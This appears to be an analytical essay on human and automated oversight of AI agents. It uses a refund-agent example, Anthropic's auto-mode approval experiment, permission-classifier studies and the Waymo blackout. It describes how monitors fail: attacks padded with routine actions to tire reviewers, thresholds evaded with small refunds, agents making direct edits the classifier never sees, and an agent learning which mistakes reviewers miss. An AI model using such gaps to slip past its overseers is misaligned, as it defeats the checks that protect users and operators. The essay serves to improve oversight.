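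Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never tire or make mistakes. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) built this fatigue into a simulation using 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases and a language model scored the rest.

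Escalating almost everything was the best policy when the reviewer never erred and a missed disaster was weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. Turan then assumed a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and loses two percentage points of reliability with each later one, to a minimum of 20%. For this reviewer, the safest policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when everything was escalated. For a reviewer who stayed perfect for 50 requests, the safest policy escalated 72%.

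No human reviewer took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which also does not account for rest. A deployer should therefore not adopt 64% as a target, and would need measured catch rates to find its own. Still, if attention declines with the number of requests, each harmless request leaves the reviewer less attentive to a later harmful one. An attacker could exploit this. In another of Turan's simulations, one malicious action came after 50 routine ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the reviewer was tired enough that the attack succeeded 40% of the time. When the guard escalated only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 routine actions.

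Turan's study measured only disagreement about risk. One language model labelled the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It called 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one. People might agree more closely, but a deployer should find out whether they do before it relies on a single score to decide what its reviewers see.

### How many agents one person can supervise

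Roboticists in the early 2000s wanted to know how many machines one operator could run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number fan-out. They estimated it from the neglect time, during which a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which the operator needs to set it right again:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

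An agent that works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of an operator's attention has a fan-out of (12 + 3)/3 = 5. Five such agents would take up all of the operator's time, bringing utilisation to 1.

The estimate assumes that the machines are alike and independent, that no two need help at once, and that the operator notices immediately when one does. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) also accounts for the time a machine spends waiting for the operator. If the agents wait 3 minutes on average, fan-out falls from 5 to 12/(3 + 3) + 1 = 3. In simulations with four drones, including the waiting time cut the estimate by up to 67%, mainly because operators did not realise that a drone needed them. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%.

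Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured how many simulated robots a person could keep busy while searching mazes for cash prizes. The averages ranged from 0.9 to 9.1, depending on the robots' speed and intelligence and on the number of obstacles. Fan-out therefore depends on the machine and the task, so a deployer cannot simply use another team's figure.

A more serious difficulty in applying these figures to oversight is that an agent may not stop when it makes a mistake. The robots in the mazes stopped when they got stuck, so the operator could see which ones needed help, but a refund agent that misreads the returns policy keeps paying refunds. For oversight, its neglect time is how long it can run before an unnoticed mistake costs more than the retailer is willing to lose. That may be much shorter than the time it can run without asking for help.

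*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among people who supervise coding agents. Eight of the 14 experienced developers interviewed usually ran three sessions at once. In an experiment with 16 developers, a planning tool and a dashboard raised the average peak number of agents running at once from 2.31 to 3.25, and the developers finished 63% more tasks per minute. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents. The experiment was small and the tasks were short, so it might have missed a modest improvement. Even so, a manager shouldn't assume that a person can oversee as many agents as they can keep busy.

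### Keeping the load within capacity

The retailer first has to decide how busy its clerks may be. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Those studies involved people controlling machines, so the figure is only a starting point for refund clerks. A 70% ceiling gives four clerks 168 minutes of review an hour, enough for 56 requests. The team with 60 requests and a wait of 2.25 minutes exceeds it. The ceiling should apply to each clerk, because a team average can hide one person who gets all the difficult cases. The retailer also has to decide what happens to requests beyond the ceiling. If the software approves them automatically, the ceiling protects the clerks but leaves customers worse off.

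One way to stay under the ceiling is to have people review mainly the requests that could do the most harm and that the retailer could not easily reverse. Suppose that 45 of 75 hourly requests are small refunds, which take a clerk 100 seconds each and which the retailer can recover if they are wrong. The other 30 are large refunds and account deletions, which take 5 minutes each. If the clerks checked all 30 of these and a random tenth of the small refunds, they would review 54% fewer requests but spend only 30% less time on review, because most of the remaining requests are the slow ones. Utilisation would fall from 94% to 66%.

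*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) tested a model that predicts which pull requests from agents will take a lot of effort to review, using simple clues such as file types and the size of the change. Across 33,707 pull requests, the 20% that the model selected included 69% of the high-effort ones. This is useful for planning reviewers' time, but effort is not the same as danger, since a one-line change can delete a database. Bartolucci and Vivo also suggest making some checks random, because adversaries who know a fixed threshold will aim just below it. For example, a customer might ask for ten refunds of exactly $50 if only larger refunds are reviewed.

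A second AI model could screen the agent's work before a person sees it. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models this screener as a judge that sends rejected work back to the agent. Suppose that 20 of 100 drafts are wrong, and the judge rejects 16 of those along with 8 good ones. People then have 76 drafts to read instead of 100, but the agent has to redo 24. Lin and Zhang prove that screening helps when human reviewers are the bottleneck. When the agents are short of computing capacity, needless rework crowds out new tasks, and the organisation should use the judge less even if the judge is idle. Because the model is designed to maximise the amount of approved work, it doesn't show how many harmful drafts a judge would miss.

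Batching reduces the attention each request takes. Olsen and Wood count the time spent recalling what a robot was doing as part of the interaction time, and a clerk who switches between unrelated cases loses time in a similar way. If one of the 3 minutes is spent finding the relevant rules, and five similar cases can share that minute, the average falls to 2.2 minutes. The load at 75 requests an hour then drops from 94% to 69%. Grouping by customer would also put the ten $50 refunds together. But collecting requests for an hour adds about half an hour to the average wait, and a button that approves the whole batch makes it easier to approve requests unread. The argument for batching is based on reasoning about interruptions and fatigue, so a deployer should test it on its own reviewers.

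The retailer can also slow the agent down. In one of Olsen and Wood's tests, cutting the speed of the simplest robots to a third raised fan-out, the number of robots one operator can run, from 0.89 to 2.54. The robots covered about the same ground in total, but slower robots do leave more time to notice a mistake. Coding agents may need slowing down more than most, since Long and colleagues cite an estimate that they write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. The retailer could pause the refund agent whenever ten requests are waiting. With four clerks taking 3 minutes per request, the last of the ten would wait about seven and a half minutes.

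Finally, the retailer can add reviewers. At 75 requests an hour, a fifth clerk would cut the mean wait from 11.25 minutes to 1.8. But a company can double its agents in an afternoon, and at 150 requests an hour it would need 11 clerks to keep them busy less than 70% of the time. Raising the refund limit from $50 to $500 would shorten the queue immediately at no wage cost, but it would also let the customer with the ten refunds take $5,000 instead of $500 before anyone had to approve a payment.

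## Whether reviewers catch what they are shown

Even if a retailer hires enough clerks to keep its queue short and give them time to read each refund request, they may still approve most of the ones it should not pay. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer blocks. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, the catch rate was under 14%.

### Automation bias, fatigue and lost skill

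Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. It develops with experience. A clerk who has seen the refund agent get four hundred cases right reasonably expects the next one to be right too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automatic system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. They made errors about 55% of the time, even when the information they needed was in front of them.

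Even a clerk who does not trust the agent at all can develop approval fatigue, the decline in attention that Turan simulated, and stop reading the requests by mid-afternoon.

A slower problem is the loss of skill. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the machine and take over when it failed. People who no longer run a process gradually forget how, yet they usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation and added that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

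Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm helps, but someone still has to check that the alarm is working.

Bainbridge's findings may not all apply to refund clerks, who make judgements rather than steer machinery, but the point about skill probably does. Clerks who used to settle complaints by hand know what a dishonest one tends to look like, while a clerk hired after the agent arrived may have seen only its proposals. Bainbridge worried about this second generation, who would take over the monitoring without the experience that made it possible.

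### Anthropic's approval experiment

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before most actions that could change something. In "auto mode", a separate AI model called the classifier approves or blocks these actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two approaches.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier. Its published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

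| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a tester review the commands that the classifier allowed would have added little. The testers caught only 6 of these 116 commands, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

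The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, so part of the fall could come from people who click quickly and reach 50 requests sooner. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low catch rate, because the testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so regular breaks alone would not have made them good reviewers.

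The experiment may understate what people can do. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer who sees a command that would delete the company's database has a strong reason to stop. But the command was plainly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have helped them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. It also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, even though a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people stop reading these requests, but points to the 11% that the classifier missed and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

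Data from real use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Users reject 3% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action, which could be correct if the other 97% are fine. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they can evidently disagree with it. But users may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of error.

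Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on).

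### How overseeing agents can weaken the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight "degrades the overseer". Users have to get a job done while supervising an agent that produces more material than anyone can read. Delegating the job also gives them less practice at looking for evidence and questioning assumptions, which they need to do to check the agent. They then fall back on shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This matters for the 39% rejection rate, because a careful decision about a plan protects the user only if the agent follows the plan.

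Poor review could also make the agent worse through training. Suppose the refund agent's developer treats the clerks' approvals as a sign of good work when training it. A tired clerk approves a short, confident summary more readily than one that lists three doubts about the customer's story. Training therefore favours confident summaries, the next version of the agent mentions fewer doubts, and the clerk has even less reason to investigate. This can happen without anyone intending it. An agent might also learn which mistakes the clerks tend to miss.

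Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it. Their evidence for skill loss includes developers' own accounts and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it is evidence of fatigue, not lost skill. The difference matters because a break may restore a clerk's attention but won't teach them to recognise fraud.

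Several of the proposed remedies make the reviewer think before approving. The retailer could show the clerk the complaint and the order, ask for a decision, and only then reveal what the agent proposes. This counters anchoring, the tendency to favour an answer already suggested, and records how often the clerk and agent disagree. But it takes about as long as settling the complaint by hand, so the retailer might do it only for a sample of complaints. For a large refund, the software could ask what evidence would change the clerk's mind, or offer a choice between options instead of a yes-or-no button.

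Employers can also change the job itself by enforcing breaks, rotating people between tasks and no longer rewarding reviewers for the number of cases they clear. They can have clerks settle some complaints without the agent, much as Bainbridge proposed that plant operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. Mitchell and colleagues drew most of these ideas from research on other kinds of automation, and a few are new proposals, so a deployer who used them would also be testing them. They acknowledge that users may dislike the systems that make them think harder.

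They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Claude Code's users have adapted, but often by turning off permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

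Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that tired people do not read explanations closely and that a fluent explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Better explanations and logs cannot make up for shifts that are too long.

They also consider the view that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that they won't need supervision. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences cannot replace oversight if the people expressing those preferences have stopped paying attention. They would check approvals against a separate measure of oversight quality. Their reply seems right for current agents. It leaves open how much supervision a far more reliable agent would need, although Bainbridge's argument suggests that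 people would find its rare mistakes especially hard to catch.

### Running a seeded-error test

A seeded-error test provides such a measure. The deployer places known errors among the real requests and counts how many the reviewers block. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind with one error per person, and the retailer could run a continuous version:

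1. Choose errors that would matter, preferably based on past incidents. They might include a refund to a card that did not pay for the order, a claim outside the returns period, and the sixth $50 refund to one customer in a week. Some should be subtle.
2. Write a harmless twin for each error, such as a sixth refund to a customer who really did buy six faulty lamps. A clerk who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
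3. Insert both at random times, including busy hours and the end of a shift, in the same format as real requests.
4. Make sure that the payment system will not pay a seeded refund even if the clerk approves it.
5. Record the decision, the time it took and how many requests the clerk had already handled.
6. Tell the clerk about a missed error soon afterwards, while the case is fresh.

At 60 requests an hour, the clerks see 480 in an eight-hour day. Five seeded errors a day would take about 15 minutes of their attention, and the twins another 15. Over eight working days, that would give 40 seeded errors. If the clerks caught 30, the catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. That is precise enough to distinguish good review from the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but not to tell whether a new screen layout has raised the rate by five points.

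Bainbridge warned against increasing a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. So the retailer should tell its clerks that management, not the agent, introduced some of the errors, and should plant only a few. Too many planted errors would also make the clerks more watchful than usual, so the result would overstate how well they catch errors in everyday review.

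Deployers need the catch rate to interpret two figures that most of them can already collect. One is the override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers reject. Suppose the override rate falls from 4% in March to 2% in June, while the catch rate on seeded errors falls from 80% to 40%. If seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, and nearly all the reviewers' rejections are correct, the agent's true error rate is the override rate divided by the catch rate, which is 0.04/0.8 = 5% in March and 0.02/0.4 = 5% in June. The agent has not improved, though a manager who saw only the override rate might conclude that it had. The share of proposals that are wrong and get through has risen from 1% to 3%.

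The other figure is review time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer for complicated cases. Either can mean people have stopped reading. Clerks may also have become faster through practice, or because somebody grouped similar cases for them, in which case the catch rate should not fall.

All this is surveillance of employees, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could later use the data to judge people's performance. Goodhart's law also applies, since a measure tends to stop being useful once people are rewarded for it. Clerks might warn one another about a seeded case, learn to recognise the invented customers, or leave a request open for two minutes before approving it unread. The retailer can discourage this by changing the errors often and keeping the scores out of decisions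 about pay. It would also help to report results for the team, because individual scores are unreliable. If each clerk sees ten seeded errors, the difference between catching seven and catching nine may well be chance.

### Letting software approve the actions

If people catch so little, the retailer might let software approve each action instead. In auto mode, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project, and a classifier judges the rest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The classifier's quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's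 staff, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

OpenAI has made a similar change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews any action by Codex that would leave its sandbox, the closed-off area where it normally works. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it sees. As with human reviewers, a high approval rate doesn't show how well the agent catches actions it should block, so its catch rate needs to be measured too.

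That rate depends heavily on the test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately vague limits, such as cleaning up old files when some of them belonged to a colleague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, later used the same tasks on newer versions of three products. The classifier in Claude Code produced these results:

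| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions | Share the classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, approval experiment | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, real cases | 52 actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 actions on vague tasks | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues | 24 actions on vague tasks | 54% |

Ji and colleagues stress that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose tasks on which authorised and unauthorised targets looked alike. They also counted actions the classifier never saw. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a file or cancelling a job, it often edited the project's records directly, and Claude Code does not check such edits. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were direct edits of this kind. The classifier also allowed 70% of the unauthorised actions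 it did see.

When Anthropic examined misses behind its 17% figure, it found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program has not obviously permitted it to overwrite the change's history.

### Blind spots that the checker shares with the agent

A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent, but Yang and colleagues found that the two often lacked the same information. Across Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agents had read. An agent proposed to delete a colleague's files and the checker agreed, because neither knew the files should be left alone.

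Changing the model did not solve this. Qwen Code used the same model as agent and checker, and approved 28 of 35 unauthorised actions. Codex used two different OpenAI models and approved 78 of 84. When Yang and colleagues used a stronger model from the same company as the checker, Codex and Qwen Code did no better. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrongly blocked actions in another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. Without harmless cases in the test, this checker would have looked excellent. Missing information accounted for nearly all the errors, so the study can't show how far related models share weaknesses of judgement.

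Writing the rule down worked much better. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating whose files the agent could touch and in which part of the system. The checkers then approved between 8% and 26% of the same 132 actions, down from between 67% and 92%, and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in view, they proposed no unauthorised action in 384 runs. If the retailer set a written limit on refunds per customer per week, the agent, the checker and the clerk would all know the rule.

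Some harm isn't visible in the request. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to first download some files using a program that secretly steals data. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A checker that could see the conversation and the command, but not what the command did, blocked 61.8% of the safe versions and let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm.

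Their alternative, Caper, runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace, tells the checker what changed, and keeps the result only if the checker approves. With that report, the same model blocked 1% of the safe twins, and harm fell to 7.8%. The median decision took about three seconds. Caper can't recall a message that has left the sandbox, so it disables the network there. Wu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the trial run and delays the damage.

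A person reading only the command would miss the same things as the software. In the case of the ten refunds, both would need the customer's total as well as the single payment.

### What to leave to people

For routine actions, the evidence favours automatic checks over asking a person to approve each one. But the comparison is with the hurried clicking that Anthropic observed, and no study here compares automatic checks with attentive experts working on their own systems. Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. OpenAI describes its reviewing agent as a complement to sandboxes and monitoring, and warns that it can make mistakes, especially when somebody is trying to deceive it.

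The retailer could let software check every refund and reserve its clerks for decisions that need their knowledge. They know things nobody has written down, such as which promotions cause confusion and which customers have a long-running dispute, so they are well placed to write the rules and judge proposed changes to how the agent works. They should also keep handling the few cases that are costly and hard to reverse. Whoever approves such a case should not benefit from its approval.

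This arrangement would relieve approval fatigue, but it could make the loss of skill worse, because clerks who see only five difficult cases a day get little practice with ordinary complaints. They would need to settle some ordinary complaints by hand every week. Because the clerks now depend on the checker to flag problems, the retailer also has to notice if it stops working. It can test the checker with the same seeded errors and matching harmless cases it gives the clerks, and repeat the test whenever a supplier changes the model.

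## When an agent asks for help and who answers

If software checks routine refunds and clerks still check the costly ones, the retailer needs a reliable way to send costly refunds to a clerk. Escalation means passing a decision from an agent or an automatic check to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. It helps only if somebody answers in time. In December 2025, so many of Waymo's driverless cars requested help at once that some stood at San Francisco junctions waiting for a reply.

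### The path of a request

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a human checkpoint as a point where the agent pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. A fixed rule can trigger a checkpoint, such as the rule that sends the refund agent's refunds above $50 to a clerk. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk actions alone, tells an operator about medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible. A gateway outside the agent enforces the tiers, so the agent can't move an action to a tier with less oversight. Rules are simple to audit, but they miss cases nobody anticipated, such as ten separate refunds of $50.

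The agent's uncertainty is another trigger. If a customer's photograph could show either a broken lamp or a badly lit one, the agent can ask for help. This catches cases that no rule describes, provided the agent can tell that it is unsure. In the study by Yang and colleagues, most unauthorised actions broke a rule that the agent had never seen, so it had no reason for doubt. A separate monitor can raise an alarm even when the agent has no doubts, for instance when one customer receives a sixth refund in a week. These triggers miss different cases, so the retailer probably needs all of them.

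The clerk then needs enough information to decide. AWS recommends showing the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions. For the ten refunds, the clerk most needs the history.

Even a prompt answer can be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that stopped on 12 January for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding, but hit no one.

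The car was right to stop, so asking for help made things worse. As of March, investigators had not determined why the assistant answered wrongly. But when the car asks a yes-or-no question, one wrong answer can set it moving again. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but that did not help here. If a clerk's answer contradicts the order system, the retailer could have the software ask a second clerk before it pays.

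Somebody also has to decide who answers the question. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that its software matches each request with any free assistant certified for that kind of question, rather than giving each assistant a set of cars to watch. The assistant then returns to the pool. A more senior team handles collisions and dealings with the police. Pooling prevents one assistant from having a long queue while another is idle.

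Every request needs a deadline and a second person to take over if the first doesn't answer. If the refund agent wants to pay $300, the first clerk might have ten minutes to answer before the request goes to a supervisor, who has twenty. If neither answers, the refund stays unpaid and the customer is told that a person will reply the next day. The deadline should depend on how soon a delay would do harm, which may be days for a refund and seconds for a car in traffic. The supervisor is a poor backup if the same rush keeps both the clerks and the supervisor busy. AWS also advises logging who decided, when and why, and tracking how many requests are waiting.

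### What happens if nobody answers

Choosing what an agent does by default when nobody answers its request is a safety decision, because the default applies when no person is exercising judgement. The default may look unimportant on an ordinary day, when the clerks miss perhaps one request in a hundred. But on a day when they miss most requests, it determines the outcome of most of the cases that the retailer had thought too risky to leave to the agent.

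If no reviewer answers, an agent can proceed with a $20 refund that the retailer can recover. Proceeding would have been wrong at the school bus, where a rule that let the car continue after thirty seconds of silence would have sent it past the children even if nobody had given a wrong answer. Proceeding by default also rewards anyone who can keep the reviewers busy. A customer who wanted a doubtful refund could send so many complaints that nobody reviewed the refund in time.

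An agent should wait for permission before deleting a customer's account, since storing it for another day costs almost nothing. But waiting can cause harm if the situation gets worse in the meantime. If an agent notices a thief using a customer's account and waits for permission to freeze it, the thief can keep spending.

The agent can also retreat to a state that its designers consider safe. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward J. Markey that a truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request for help goes unanswered. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, points out that such plans assume a vehicle can get off the road without the help it has just asked for.

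Retreating can also be the most dangerous choice. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* describes a 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi stopped after a collision, then tried to pull over and dragged a pedestrian who was trapped underneath. The car should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is sensible after most collisions.

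Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue driving. Smith has argued for years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that the term needs a minimum standard, and that a car doesn't meet it by pausing in a busy lane in a way a human driver would not.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars drive themselves, and remote assistants give them information or suggest a path. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request an assistant's confirmation before crossing. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution in the early days of its service.

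On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable difficulty with the dark signals. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to their depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and the assistants took longer to reply. A car that has asked for confirmation waits until it gets an answer, so some cars stayed where they were. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up the parking or recall of the remaining cars.

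*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, records two cases in which Waymo cars blocked emergency crews. In one, a disabled car stopped an ambulance that had been dispatched at 5:14 pm. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28, then again at 5:55 to ask when someone would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. In the other, a car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

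Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours in total on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets, which it did, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. There were 829 cars in the area, so many of the stops must have been repeats, although SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo adds that some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

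The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and its average performance per signal was good. But that average counts a car that delays an ambulance the same as one that delays nobody. The failures were also concentrated in one evening, when the city's emergency services were already receiving far more calls than usual.

Suspending the service did not clear the roads either. The city received most reports of stalled cars between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. The backlog can't have caused every obstruction, though. At 2:20 pm, more than two hours before the surge in requests, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car out of the way.

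### Why so many cars waited at once

A pool of assistants works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars each send an average of one request an hour and an assistant needs 30 seconds to answer. One car needs help with roadworks and another with a badly parked van, so the total stays close to 800 and would exceed 900 in fewer than one hour in a thousand. Ten assistants can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so the queue stays short.

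During a blackout, every car needs to ask for help after each five minutes of driving. The ten assistants can still answer only 20 questions a minute, so about 100 of the 800 cars are moving at any moment, and each car waits about 35 minutes for its next answer. Keeping the whole fleet moving would take at least 80 assistants, who would have little to do on a normal day.

Staffing for average demand fails here because the requests share a cause. According to its letter to Markey, Waymo plans staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, and from projected trips and mileage. Records of ordinary Saturdays would lead it to staff the next Saturday for ordinary demand.

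Software agents face the same problem. The retailer's refund agents are copies of one model with one set of instructions, so the rest will also struggle with any case that one copy can't handle. If a supplier changed its product codes overnight, every copy might fail to find its orders and ask the same four clerks what to do.

In San Francisco, stopping also added to the danger. Unlike a refund request waiting in a queue, a stopped car blocks the road for everyone behind it, including other robotaxis. Before Waymo had given its explanation, Smith speculated that the company had no good way to sort requests by urgency. A car at the back of a jam can't move even if its request is answered first, so answering requests in order of arrival may not clear the jam. Waymo later told the city that it had created a system for prioritising problems.

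The hotline failed at the same time as the car-to-assistant channel. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers to first responders. A dispatcher calling about a blocked ambulance therefore had to wait because of the same problem they were trying to report. The retailer should let people report a runaway agent without going through that agent's own review queue.

### What Waymo changed and what it withheld

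Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which informs all the cars there of the outage. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo manager, Chinmay Jain, saying that cars meeting dark lights in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". One person's decision then replaces thousands of separate answers. In the example above, this would help more than having twice the staff, which would still leave 600 cars standing. But a mistaken instruction would also reach the whole fleet, so the person who sends it needs more care and authority than an assistant answering one car.

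At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said it had increased training for hotline staff. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, the ratio of remote operators to cars in its fleet, or when it would add enough capacity to answer faster. The Voice of San Francisco reports that in January Waymo had also refused to give the regulator the number of stops, calling it a trade secret. Waymo published the number three weeks later.

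Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for roughly every 43 cars. Those assistants serve every city where Waymo operates. The figures don't cover staffing on the night of the blackout.

Even the right ratio for that night would not show whether Waymo had enough people, because that also depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long an answer takes. Waymo says the average reply takes seconds. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their vehicles need remote help, and all seven refused to say. An outsider therefore can't calculate how close any of them is to having too few people, but the retailer can do this for its own agents because it knows both numbers.

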